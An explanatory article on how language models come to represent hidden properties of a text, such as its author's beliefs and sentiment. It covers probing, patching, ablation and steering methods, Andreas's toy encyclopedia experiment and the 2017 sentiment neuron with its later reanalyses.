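# Author identity and sentiment as latent variables in language model representations

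## How a text's hidden causes can show up inside a language model

A language model assigns a probability to every candidate for the next word or word fragment, given the text before it. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, defines a language model as this conditional distribution, p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁). Developers train the model by adjusting its internal settings over a very large collection of documents so that the words that actually came next receive higher probability. This training includes no labels for who wrote a document or how the writer felt. Researchers have nevertheless recovered both, to varying degrees, from the numbers that models compute while processing text. A well-known early example is the "sentiment neuron" that a group at OpenAI found in 2017.

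A text's author, sentiment (the writer's positive or negative attitude) and topic are latent variables, meaning unstated properties of how the text came about that shape its words. These properties are hard to separate because they often occur together. A food critic writes mostly about restaurants, and angry reviews of appliances tend to mention parts that failed. On a new subject, the critic would be recognizable by style, the habits of wording, punctuation and construction that stay with a writer when the subject changes. A model might carry information about the critic's style, or only about restaurants.

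In Andreas's account, a person with certain beliefs and desires forms an intention to communicate, the intention produces words, and only the words reach the model. If a text opens by offering the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient, that narrows down what else its author is likely to believe, and predicting the rest of the text well depends on that. Andreas calls this account a simplification, since training data also include machine-generated text and text that people wrote with no particular message in mind.

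A language model computes output probabilities from input text through a series of layers. A hidden state is the vector, or list of numbers, that the model holds at one position in the text after one layer; papers also call it an activation or an embedding. In a recurrent network, the older design, a vector passes from word to word and changes at each step. Most current models are transformers, in which each position has its own running vector, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the insides of neural networks, expresses the new state as the sum of the old state and the outputs of an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block brings in information from other positions, and the feed-forward block transforms the information already at this one.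 Because each layer adds to the stream, information from an early layer can remain there for a much later layer to use.

### Why predicting the next word rewards inferring its source

Suppose that 70% of the reviews on a shopping site are positive. At any given position, the word "great" has probability 0.10 in positive reviews and 0.01 in negative ones, while "broke" has probability 0.005 in positive reviews and 0.045 in negative ones. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the words are independent of one another given the sentiment.

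Before any word has appeared, the best prediction for "great" averages over the two kinds of review, giving 0.70 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.01 = 0.073. Suppose the first word is "broke". The probability of a positive review that starts this way is 0.70 × 0.005 = 0.0035, and the probability of a negative one is 0.30 × 0.045 = 0.0135, so the probability that this review is positive falls to 0.0035 / 0.017, or about 0.21. The probabilities of a latent variable's possible values, given the text so far, are called the posterior. The prediction for "great" also falls, to 0.21 × 0.10 + 0.79 × 0.01, or about 0.029. Both numbers change again as more words appear.

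| Words so far | Posterior for a positive review | Probability that "great" comes next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0.70 | 0.073 |
| "broke" | 0.21 | 0.029 |
| "broke", "broke" | 0.03 | 0.013 |
| "broke", "great" | 0.72 | 0.075 |

A model that ignored sentiment would still give "great" a probability of 0.073 after "broke", about two and a half times too high. The training loss for each word is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that word. Counting only whether the next word is "great", the unrevised prediction has an average loss about 0.019 higher, in natural-log units, than the revised one. The difference is small, but the model can reduce its loss in the same way for every other word whose frequency depends on sentiment, in every review in the training data.

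Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024), in *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, turn this into a general argument. A model computes its next-word probabilities from a hidden state, so whatever in the earlier text bears on the next word has to survive in that state. If the text comes from one of a fixed set of possible sources h, then

p(next word | text so far) = Σₕ p(next word | h) × p(h | text so far).

The last factor is the posterior, and the prediction depends on the past only through it. De Finetti's theorem, a result about sequences whose order does not matter, extends the argument beyond a fixed list of sources.

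Zhang and colleagues also tested the idea on small transformers trained on sequences of numbers. Each sequence came from a bell curve with its own centre and spread. From the hidden state at the tenth number, a simple readout recovered that number and the summary statistics that determine the posterior over centre and spread. It recovered the other nine numbers only roughly, so the network had discarded most of the raw data even though the hidden state's 128 entries had ample room for it.

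The argument applies only loosely to real text. It concerns a perfect predictor, and it does not determine how a model stores the posterior. A hidden state could instead hold running counts of "great" and "broke", since the posterior can be computed from them. The argument also does not require a model to separate latent variables that predict the same words. If every angry review were about a toaster, one number could represent both the anger and the toaster.

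### Tools for reading hidden states

A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train on a model's frozen hidden states to test whether a property can be read from them. For example, they might run 10,000 reviews through a model, keep the hidden state at the last word of each, and train a probe on 8,000 of them to predict the star rating. If the probe predicts the ratings of the remaining 2,000 well, the hidden states carry information about the rating. This doesn't show that the model uses that information, a point that *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), another survey of the field, puts as "decodability is not causality". The property may also be present when the probe predicts poorly, in a form that this probe cannot fit.

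A direction is a line in the space of hidden states along which a property varies, and projection gives a text's position on that line. For example, if a hidden state had two numbers, (3, 4), instead of the usual thousands, and sentiment varied along the direction (1, 0), the projection would be 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3, on the positive side. A state of (−2, 4) would fall on the negative side. The weights of a linear probe define such a direction, as does the average hidden state over positive reviews minus the average over negative ones.

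A direction that sorts new texts well is evidence that the property has a simple geometry in that model, at least on that kind of text, but the model may also represent the property in other ways. For Barez and colleagues, the idea that models store concepts as directions is a useful approximation with known counterexamples. The subtraction also picks up anything else that differs between the two sets of reviews, such as topic.

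### Tools for changing them

Activation patching replaces part of a model's hidden state with its value from another input, to see how the output changes. Suppose a model gives "great" a probability of 0.029 after the complaint "The kettle broke. It is" and 0.073 after the neutral text "The kettle came. It is". If copying one layer's state from the neutral run into the complaint run raises the probability from 0.029 to 0.062, the copy has restored (0.062 − 0.029) / (0.073 − 0.029), or 75%, of the difference.

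Such a result shows that the copied part carries information that affects the output, but which information it carries depends on the pair of texts. Copying in a state from a review of a novel, for example, changes the topic along with the sentiment. The percentage also becomes unstable when the two starting figures are nearly equal.

Ablation removes a component or direction from the hidden states to see what the model can no longer do. To remove a direction w from a state h, one subtracts the part of h that lies along w, leaving h − (h·w / ‖w‖²)w. When w is (1, 0), this turns (3, 4) into (0, 4). If "broke" then no longer lowers the probability of "great", something along that direction was necessary for the effect. If nothing changes, the model may hold the same information elsewhere. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of probing, describes an experiment in which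 Elazar and colleagues erased properties such as part of speech from a language model's states. Some properties that probes read easily mattered little to the model's predictions.

Steering changes what a model writes by adding a vector to its hidden states, or fixing a unit's value, during generation. For example, adding 2 × (1, 0) to the hidden state (3, 4) gives (5, 4). If the model's reviews then become more positive, the direction has a causal effect on sentiment, though how it produces that effect remains open. Barez and colleagues caution that a steering vector may shift several features at once or work through an unintended pathway, and that a vector found on one kind of text may fail on another.

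### Why a high probe score can mislead

A reader can infer a review's sentiment from its words, so any hidden state that preserves the words also preserves the sentiment. A flexible enough probe can then infer the sentiment by itself. Its score would mostly reflect what it learned from its training labels rather than what the model computed.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes on ELMo, a recurrent language model, to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary, so that "cat" might always count as a verb. Because the tags were random, a probe could only predict them by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as the probe's score on the real task minus its score on the control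 task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Accuracy alone does not distinguish the three probes. The control task shows that the largest could have reached its score mostly by memorising, which is the main reason researchers prefer linear probes.

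The other usual check is to fit the same probe to an untrained control model, a network with random weights. Hewitt and Liang placed a random recurrent network on top of ELMo's word vectors, and a linear probe on it tagged 96.3% of words correctly, against 96.6% for ELMo's trained second layer. Selectivity differed far more, at 20.6 for the random network and 31.4 for the trained layer, because the probe on the random network relied much more on recognising individual words. This is a risk for sentiment too, since a probe that recognises "great" and "awful" will do well on nearly any network that preserves the identity of words.

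Control tasks also have weaknesses. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that even linear probes can score well on random labels, because hidden states have so many dimensions. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that a state that encodes a word's identity also encodes, in effect, the random tag assigned to that word, so a high control score does not reflect the probe alone. Belinkov raises a more serious difficulty for questions about authors. Assigning each word a random tag suits properties of words, but it is less clear what should replace this for properties of whole sentences, let alone documents.

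One control for a suspected shortcut is to shuffle labels only among examples that match on it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would make a successful patch. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. On AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1, the real probes beat the shuffled-label probes by an average of 0.284 on hidden states from Llama 3.1 8B. With Qwen 2.5 7B, their average lead was 0.263. A similar control for authorship would shuffle the authors' names among texts on the same subject.

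A probe can pass comparisons with a control task and an untrained model and still have found the wrong property of the text, even if that property is real. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can happen even under ideal conditions. Suppose the first number of a hidden state is sentiment and the second is product type, and the training set holds only praised books, at (1, 1), and panned toys, at (−1, −1). Sentiment alone separates the two groups perfectly, with a margin of 1 on each side. The diagonal direction (1, 1) also separates them, with a margin of √2, about 1.41, and standard training favours the wider margin. The resulting probe scores 100% but gives a praised toy, at (1, −1), a projection of zero. The proof also covers milder cases where the second property matches the first only for the examples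 nearest the boundary.

The same mistake spoils the ablation. Removing the diagonal direction leaves the praised toy at (1, −1), with its sentiment intact, but moves the praised book to (0, 0), erasing both its sentiment and its product type. If the model then performs worse, either loss could be the cause.

A probe can also correctly detect a property that a model doesn't use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help with the task. A probe still identified the tense of new sentences from one of these networks with 78.4% accuracy, compared with 80.4% for a network trained on the same amount of mixed-tense data and 50% for guessing. Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors, since both accuracies fell to about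 63% when the networks started from random vectors instead. In another test, on artificial strings, a probe could detect a letter that the experimenters had inserted at random and that was irrelevant to the task.

*Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues, 2026) compares models that judge whether two passages share an author. The models had the same starting network, training data and training objective, and differed only in how they compared the passages. One that matched passages word by word placed 48.5% of the correct passages among its top twenty results, compared with 12.1% for one that first averaged each passage into a single vector. Yet linear probes read features such as word length, punctuation density and the frequency of function words (words like "the" and "of") about equally well from both models, at every layer,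 and also from an off-the-shelf model with no authorship training. But patching showed that the information that decided the score came together in the early to middle layers of the averaging model and later in the word-by-word model.

### Three questions for every experiment

A probe's accuracy on new texts shows whether the property can be read out, provided it is compared with the score of an untrained network and, better still, with that of a plain word count.

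To show that a model uses its representation of a latent variable, such as author identity or sentiment, researchers have to patch, ablate or steer the hidden states and find that the output changes in the expected way.

The choice of texts matters more than the method for telling whether a model represents author identity or sentiment, or only something correlated with it. The texts must include cases where the property and its correlate vary separately, such as one author writing on two subjects, two authors writing on the same subject, or a warm review of a kettle that broke.

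## A toy encyclopedia written by three kinds of author

Because nobody has a complete list of what a real writer believes, Andreas invented an encyclopedia whose authors differ only in their beliefs. Each article is a list of propositions such as "cats are mammals". A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both, including any contradictions. Each type writes a third of the articles, and each article has a single author, who writes only what they believe.

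Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, with no author labels, and trained an LSTM to predict them. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network in which learned "gates" control how much of the old hidden state to keep at each step and how much of the new item to add, so the network can retain information from the start of an article until the end. The hidden state in this LSTM had 512 numbers.

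Knowing the author's type helps with prediction. Suppose that A and B are the same size and share nothing. If an article opens with a particular proposition from A, an A-type author is twice as likely to have written it as an O-type author, who chooses from twice as many propositions. Each further proposition from A doubles the odds. After five in a row, the odds are 32 to 1, and the next proposition has a 98.5% probability of coming from A, up from 50% at the start. A single proposition from B would then show that the author is O-type, since only O-type authors mix the two.

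When Andreas sampled new articles from the trained network, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author and 36% only with an O-type author. A network that had learned only how common each proposition is would have produced almost only O-type articles, because ten independent draws all come from A about once in a thousand tries. The O-type share may be slightly above a third because one stray proposition from B turns an A-type article into an O-type one.

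Andreas then trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the fifth token (the unit of text that a model reads at each step). The probe identified the author's type in 98% of new articles. Andreas also averaged the hidden states from A-type articles and started the network from that average. The network produced A-type text 89% of the time and O-type text the rest of the time.

### The best possible score

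No probe could have reached 100% accuracy, because some O-type articles look one-sided by chance. An O-type author's first five propositions all come from A with probability 1/32 and all from B with the same probability, for a total of 1/16. The best guess for any article that looks one-sided is the matching one-sided author, which is wrong for these O-type articles. O-type authors write a third of the articles, so the unavoidable error is 1/3 × 1/16 = 1/48, or about 2.1%, and the highest possible accuracy is about 97.9%.

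| Propositions read | Chance that an O-type article still looks one-sided | Best possible accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 66.7% |
| 2 | 1/2 | 83.3% |
| 3 | 1/4 | 91.7% |
| 4 | 1/8 | 95.8% |
| 5 | 1/16 | 97.9% |

This calculation assumes that A and B are disjoint and equal in size, that authors draw each proposition independently, and that each proposition is a single token. Andreas specifies only that A and B differ, but the 98% score rules out many alternatives. If A and B shared half their propositions, the ceiling would drop to about 90%. If one set were twice the size of the other, the ceiling would be 95.5%. If each proposition took three tokens, the network would be partway through its second proposition at the fifth token, and no probe could do better than 83%.

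Drawing without repeats would raise the best possible score, because an O-type author who has used up some of A becomes more likely to pick from B. The effect is largest when each set has only ten propositions, the fewest that could fill an article, and even then the best possible score is 98.9%. The probe was therefore probably within a percentage point of the best possible score.

Under the same assumptions, however, a simple rule reaches the ceiling. It counts how many of the first five propositions come from A and labels the author A-type if all five do, B-type if none do, and O-type otherwise. Andreas reports no score for an untrained network, so the 98% alone does not show how much training contributed. The 89% result is better evidence that the network uses what it has inferred, since only 31% of its articles were A-type without the intervention.

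The toy also cannot separate the writer from the subject matter, because its authors have no style and an author's type is the set of propositions the author draws from. A hidden state that encodes "this article is about A things" would pass all of these tests.

### Beliefs, desires and intentions

Andreas uses the encyclopedia to informally demonstrate two claims about real language models. The first, which the probe supports, is that models predicting the next word sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the text's author and of other people it mentions. The second is that these representations affect what the model writes next, much as a person's state of mind affects what that person says. Starting the network from an average A-type state supports this second claim.

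Andreas's account of how people come to write what they do follows the belief-desire-intention model of the philosopher Michael Bratman. A belief B assigns probabilities to the possible states of the world, and a desire D ranks possible future states. I stands for the resulting intention and U for the utterance. A reviewer might believe that a kettle has a faulty switch, want other buyers to avoid it, form the intention to warn them, and write "Don't buy this". The probability of a text is then

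p(U) = Σ p(U | I) × p(I | B, D) × p(B, D),

where the sum runs over every combination of belief, desire and intention. In the encyclopedia only the beliefs vary, and the authors have no goal beyond listing them.

People have beliefs before they start writing, but a model starting from a blank page is not committed to any author. The first words it samples narrow down who could have written them, and later words have to be consistent with that narrower set of authors. Andreas therefore attributes beliefs to the author a model is imitating at the time, and denies that a model trained on many incompatible authors has beliefs as a whole.

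For real models, Andreas relies on earlier experiments, including the sentiment neuron, which the next section covers. In one, Li and colleagues used linear probes to read the state of objects in a story or laboratory protocol, with up to 97% accuracy. After they edited a beaker's representation from full to empty, the model never wrote an instruction to pour it out. In another, Lin and colleagues asked questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised the share of truthful answers from about 38% to 58%, while a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20%. This suggests that models infer an author's goals, but Lin and colleagues did not examine any hidden states.

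*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) proposes that a model tracks what each character in a text believes by numbering characters, objects and states in order of appearance and binding the numbers into triples. In this account, the model answers a question about a character by following the matching triple back to the word for the state.

Andreas also concedes several failures. Even with the Professor Smith prompt, 42% of the answers were wrong. Models had trouble with negation and with tracking which object a text meant, and they sometimes contradicted themselves within a few sentences. Andreas suggests three causes. Models that learn a hidden variable without labels often learn the wrong one, a person's full state of mind would not fit in the few thousand tokens models could then read at once, and a fixed amount of computation per word is too little for open-ended planning.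 The experiments show only narrow aspects of belief and intention in English text, not a general representation of either.

### Authors who are many and inconsistent

The argument applies to web text only if knowing some of an author's statements helps predict the rest. Andreas argues that it does, because most documents are locally coherent even though the web as a whole is not. But the encyclopedia has just three types of author, all perfectly consistent, and 10,000 articles to learn them from.

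In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when authors are less reliable. Their simulated authors wrote arithmetic equations in which each operator had a true meaning and a false one, and an author used the true meaning of a given operator only some of the time. A small transformer had to predict how an author would use an operator it had never seen that author use. When some of the other authors were truthful about nearly everything, the model correctly predicted that a mostly truthful author would be truthful about the new operator too. When each of the others was truthful about a different pair of operators, it predicted that the same author would be wrong, apparently because the most similar author in the training data was wrong about that operator. The model therefore needed groups of authors whose beliefs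 went together to infer one belief correctly from another. The task was easier than it would be with real text in one respect, because every equation began with a token that named its author.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence of such groupings in real text, drawn from 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled events as true or false. Two events from the same article were both false in 0.09% of pairs, about twice the 0.044% expected by chance. This clustering is far weaker than in the encyclopedia. The labels also record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so some of the clustering may come from articles about things that did not occur rather than from unreliable writers.

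A model can learn a pattern even when it is weak or rare. Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers on pairs of statements. Both statements were correct in 99% of the pairs and random in the other 1%. The models memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches. After about 7,500 batches, a linear probe could detect whether the first statement was correct. At around the same time, the models became less confident of the correct answer after a false statement.

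Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, behaved similarly. Putting two false sentences before a factual statement, instead of true ones, made the correct ending about 4.5 times less likely. Adding the difference between the average "true" and "false" hidden states made the correct ending more likely again. This supports both of Andreas's claims for one very simple property of a text's source, namely whether it has been accurate so far.

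Predicting the opinions of real people is much harder. Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues (2025), in *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs*, gave nine open models an average of 16 earlier stances from each of 5,775 users of a debate website and asked whether the user would agree with a new proposition. The average F1 score rose from 50.5 with no information about the user to 56.5 with the earlier stances, where guessing scores about 50. Demographic details alone did almost as well, at 56.0, and the best model reached 63.5 with both. The highest achievable score is unknown and might not be much higher, because someone's view of euthanasia may reveal little about their view of chess. The models were also small, at 3 to 14 billion parameters, and had to state their predictions in words, which may understate what their hidden states contain.

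### Tests on current models

*The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) found such a gap in Llama 3.1 8B. When asked for the party of a member of the US Congress from a single tweet, the model was right 64.4% of the time, while a linear probe on its hidden states separated Republican from Democratic tweets with an AUROC of 0.945. The two figures measure different things, since many tweets carry no sign of party and AUROC does not require a decision on each one, but the probe clearly found information that the model's answers did not reflect.

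But Tam did not hold the topic fixed. One of the most informative Republican components responded to tweets about the tax authorities, immigration enforcement and energy, and a Democratic one responded to tweets about voting rights. Much of the score could therefore come from what each party tweets about. Tam also doesn't describe testing the probe on members left out of training, so it may have scored higher by recognising individual politicians. Experiments on novelists, covered later, examine individual authors more directly.

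Steering the model left along the probe's direction made it complete "Medicare for All would" with praise for universal coverage, while steering it right produced "a nightmare for taxpayers". Results on other prompts were less consistent. When steered left on a prompt about adding seats to the Supreme Court, the model invented a quotation from Barack Obama opposing the idea. The direction seems to influence whom the model imitates or quotes more reliably than the position it takes.

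Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, tested more directly whether beliefs belong to the imitated author. They trained probes to tell true statements from false ones on uncontroversial facts, then told Llama 3.1 8B to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican. The probes stayed accurate on uncontroversial facts, except for one whose accuracy fell from 97% to 88% under the conservative instruction. On contested claims that liberals tend to accept, one probe's median probability of "true" was 86% with no instruction, 98% under the liberal instruction, and well below 50% under the conservative instruction. Andreas's account would predict this result, although the instructions stated the author's politics, so the model did not have to infer them from a text.

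Today's assistants complicate Andreas's view that a model as a whole has no beliefs. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 differently worded questions about each of 500 cases in three domains, such as whether a patient has kidney disease. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. For the most capable models, a single number per case, interpreted as a degree of belief, predicted the held-out answers well, ranking pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. The encyclopedia network would fail a comparable test because one of its articles may assert what another denies.

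Further training may explain the difference. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, build on Andreas and others to argue that a model first learns to imitate many characters and developers then train it to play one, the assistant, more consistently. On this view, the stable beliefs that Smolin and Wilder measured belong to the assistant character. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is. Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's estimate can shift while it reasons through a case, so separate runs of the same model may end up with different beliefs.

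Training on text from a single point of view can instil the belief behind it. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained ten models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each training set reflected one of six beliefs about oneself, such as being incapable or lovable, but almost never named it. After training, the models chose the reply that matched the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often, from a baseline of 16.7%, on questions about other matters, including how they explained events and coped with problems. Mixing in reactions from a second belief weakened the effect. The models did not always learn exactly the right belief. Training on "unlovable" increased replies that expressed worthlessness even more than those that expressed being unlovable.

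## The sentiment neuron of 2017

Andreas chose the encyclopedia's latent variable in advance, but researchers at OpenAI found the sentiment neuron unexpectedly, in a network they had trained on product reviews. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) wanted to find out whether a network trained only to predict the next character would learn anything as abstract as a writer's attitude. Earlier general-purpose text representations had done poorly at judging sentiment, and the researchers suspected a mismatch between the subject matter of the training text and that of the tests. One well-known network had been trained on novels but tested on reviews of consumer goods.

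They therefore trained on 82 million Amazon reviews from 1996 to 2014, about 38 billion bytes of text (one byte holds one character of ordinary English), without the star ratings. The network was a multiplicative LSTM, an LSTM variant in which each input character can update the hidden state by its own rule. It had one layer of 4,096 units, each holding one number. One pass through the reviews took a month on four graphics processors. By the end, the network averaged 1.12 bits per byte, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 46% for the correct next character.

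### How one unit stood out

Radford and colleagues then ran reviews labeled positive or negative through the frozen network. They kept the 4,096 numbers it held after the last character, squeezed each into the range from −1 to 1, and fitted a logistic regression to the resulting values. This linear probe converts a weighted sum of these values into a probability that the review is positive.

The fitting included an L1 penalty, which penalizes the sum of the absolute values of the probe's weights. Suppose unit A is 0.8 after a positive review and −0.8 after a negative one, while unit B carries the same information at half the strength. To produce a total of 2 for a positive review, the probe can put a weight of 2.5 on A or a weight of 5 on B. Any mixture has a larger L1 penalty than A alone, so B gets a weight of zero. The more common L2 penalty uses the sum of the squared weights instead.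 A alone would then have a penalty of 6.25, while weights of 2 on A and 1 on B would have a penalty of only 5, so the probe would use both.

The L1 penalty worked better when labels were scarce, which suggests that most units were irrelevant to sentiment. OpenAI's announcement of the result, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), says the team noticed that the probe was using surprisingly few units. When they looked more closely, they found that one of those units predicted sentiment almost by itself.

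On IMDB film reviews, the distribution of the sentiment neuron's final values had two peaks, one for negative reviews and one for positive. A threshold between the peaks classified 92.30% of test reviews correctly, while a probe on all 4,096 units reached 92.88%. Radford and colleagues concluded that this unit held almost all the information the network retained about sentiment.

An earlier classifier that counted words and short phrases had scored 91.87% on the same reviews, less than half a point below the unit. The unit's main advantage was that it needed few labels, since the only thing to learn was a cut-off on one number, while the earlier classifier had to learn a value for every phrase from labelled reviews.

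The reduced need for labels was clearest on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews. A probe on all the units scored 91.8%, while the previous best system, an ensemble of 30 models, scored 90.2%. The probe matched an older neural network trained on all 6,920 labelled sentences after training on 11 of them, and it matched the ensemble after training on 232.

The unit's value also changed as the network processed text, with large jumps at words such as "best" and "horrendous". In a complaint that 99.8 percent of something "got lost in the film", OpenAI observed a drop after "lost" and a bigger one at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" has no sentiment of its own. The network was apparently doing more than adding up a score for each word.

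### Setting the unit by hand

To test whether the network used the unit, Radford and colleagues fixed its value at +1 or −1 for every character while the network generated reviews. The output at +1 included "Best hammock ever!" and a favorable review of a pair of trousers, while the output at −1 included the phrase "A waste of time and money". Andreas's evidence includes this early example of steering.

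With the neuron fixed at −1, every sample contained something negative, but some also contained praise. One began "Great little item" but went on to include a complaint about fitting it to a crib. Radford and colleagues suggest that this may be because the training data contained more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. They published a handful of samples and did not report how often fixing the neuron produced the intended sentiment.

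Adelani, Mai and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models*, tested whether fixing the sentiment unit's value helps generated reviews keep the sentiment of real ones. They gave a network of the same design as the 2017 model 1,000 real reviews from each of two websites and had it write 20 new reviews from each review. A separate classifier, about 96% accurate, checked whether the new reviews had the same sentiment as the originals. On Amazon reviews, fixing the unit to the right value raised the share that matched from 63.2% to 70.7%. On Yelp reviews, it did not raise the share, which was 70.1% with the unit fixed and 71.0% without.

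These figures understate the unit's influence in one respect, because the network had already read the original review and the unit would often have been near the right value before it was set by hand. But holding it at the extreme still left about three reviews in ten with the wrong sentiment. The unit influences the sentiment of the network's writing but doesn't fully determine it, so it was only loosely the "direct dial" that OpenAI described in its announcement.

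### Limits that the discoverers reported

Accuracy on 598,000 Yelp reviews of businesses levelled off after about ten labelled examples, rising little more than one point as the number of labels grew ten-thousand-fold. It ended at 95.22%, slightly below the 95.64% of a linear classifier using the 500,000 most frequent words and phrases. Radford and colleagues give two main reasons. Yelp reviewers write about hospitality, location and atmosphere, which rarely come up in product reviews. The network also processed text one character at a time, and by the end of a long review its state mostly reflected the last few sentences.

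The model did worse the further a text was from a review. On a test of how close two sentences are in meaning, many of them descriptions of images, its scores had a correlation of 0.79 with the reference scores, compared with 0.87 for the best system. It was no better than other methods at telling subjective sentences from objective ones. Even on the Stanford sentences, it scored slightly below the best system on fine-grained sentiment grading, with 52.9% against 53.6%.

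Puri, Kirby and colleagues (2018) reproduced the result at NVIDIA in *Large Scale Language Modeling*, retraining the network in hours by using more processors and lower-precision arithmetic. The versions they compared with the original were 90.2% to 91.5% accurate on the Stanford sentences and 91.7% to 92.5% accurate on IMDB. A network with twice as many units reached 93.8% on the Stanford sentences.

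### How special the unit was

In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) tested whether the sentiment information was confined to one unit. They trained probes on all the units of the released network, on all except the sentiment neuron, and on the sentiment neuron alone.

| Units given to the probe | Stanford sentences | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
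| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 4,096 | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All but the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| The sentiment neuron alone | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Deleting the unit lowered the score by at most 0.7 points and slightly raised it on one dataset, so the other units held enough information about sentiment to replace it. Using the unit alone lowered the score by less than a point on IMDB, the dataset on which Radford and colleagues had based their conclusion, but by about three points on each of the others. On the Stanford sentences, that meant about 39% more errors. IMDB reviews are roughly ten times longer than the texts in the other three sets and often repeat their verdict, which may be why a single unit predicts their sentiment so well.

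Donnelly and Roegiest also drew 1,000 random sets of 100 units, and most of these sets beat the sentiment neuron on the Stanford sentences. A few other single units came close to it, though many predicted sentiment poorly. The sentiment neuron still seems unusual, since it takes about a hundred ordinary units to match it. But the experiment refutes the stronger claim that the other units contain hardly any sentiment information.

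The deletion test is weak evidence about whether the network needs the unit, because Donnelly and Roegiest removed it from the probe's inputs after the network had finished reading. Until then, every unit could influence every other at each character, so information from the sentiment neuron had hundreds of steps in which to spread. A proper ablation would hold the unit at a neutral value while the network was reading.

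They also tested what the probe measures by adding the single word "Wonderful" to the end of every Stanford test sentence. The accuracy of the probe on all the units fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. Adding "Terrible" instead reduced it to 72.16%. On IMDB, one added word barely changed accuracy, but ten copies of "Wonderful" reduced it to 50.30%. A probe on each unit's average over the whole text was almost unaffected, scoring 89.13% on the Stanford sentences with "Wonderful" added. However, it usually scored lower than the first probe on unaltered short reviews.

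The final hidden state seems to track the sentiment of the latest words more than the writer's settled opinion, though a human reader might also hesitate over a warm review that ended in "Terrible". Radford and colleagues had called the unit an estimate of "local sentiment". Neither kind of probe handled implicit attitudes well. Both failed on a sentence that described a film as the result of putting Orwell, Kafka, George Lucas and several others into a blender.

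The unit's success on film and restaurant reviews shows that it was not tied to one kind of product. But Amazon also sells films, and all of these texts are reviews, in which the writer's attitude nearly always matches the quality of the thing reviewed. None of these experiments used texts in which the two differ.

### Why one unit?

Radford and colleagues call this an open question and make two guesses. One is that sentiment is unusually useful for predicting the text of reviews because it affects so many of the words. They consider it unrealistic to expect a network trained on novels, mostly romance and fantasy, to preserve the exact sentiment of a review. The usefulness of sentiment would explain why the network tracked it so accurately, but not why the estimate was largely in one unit.

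The other guess concerns the architecture. An LSTM updates each unit separately:

new value = f × old value + i × candidate value,

where the gates f and i are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh for each unit at each character. With f near 1 and i near 0, a unit keeps its value for a long time, whatever happens in the others. Suppose instead that the network stored sentiment as the sum of two units, one keeping 99% of its value at each character and the other 95%. After 100 characters, the first would retain 37% of its original value and the second 0.6%. To preserve the estimate, the network would have to keep both sets of gates in step, whereas one unit needs only one set. Researchers had already found LSTM units that kept track of the position within a line or of whether the text was inside quotation marks.

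These gates do not guarantee one unit per concept. *Concept neurons*, a University of Freiburg project, built on the 2017 result by looking for parts of speech in another LSTM that read text byte by byte. Some parts of speech could be read from one unit, while others required several.

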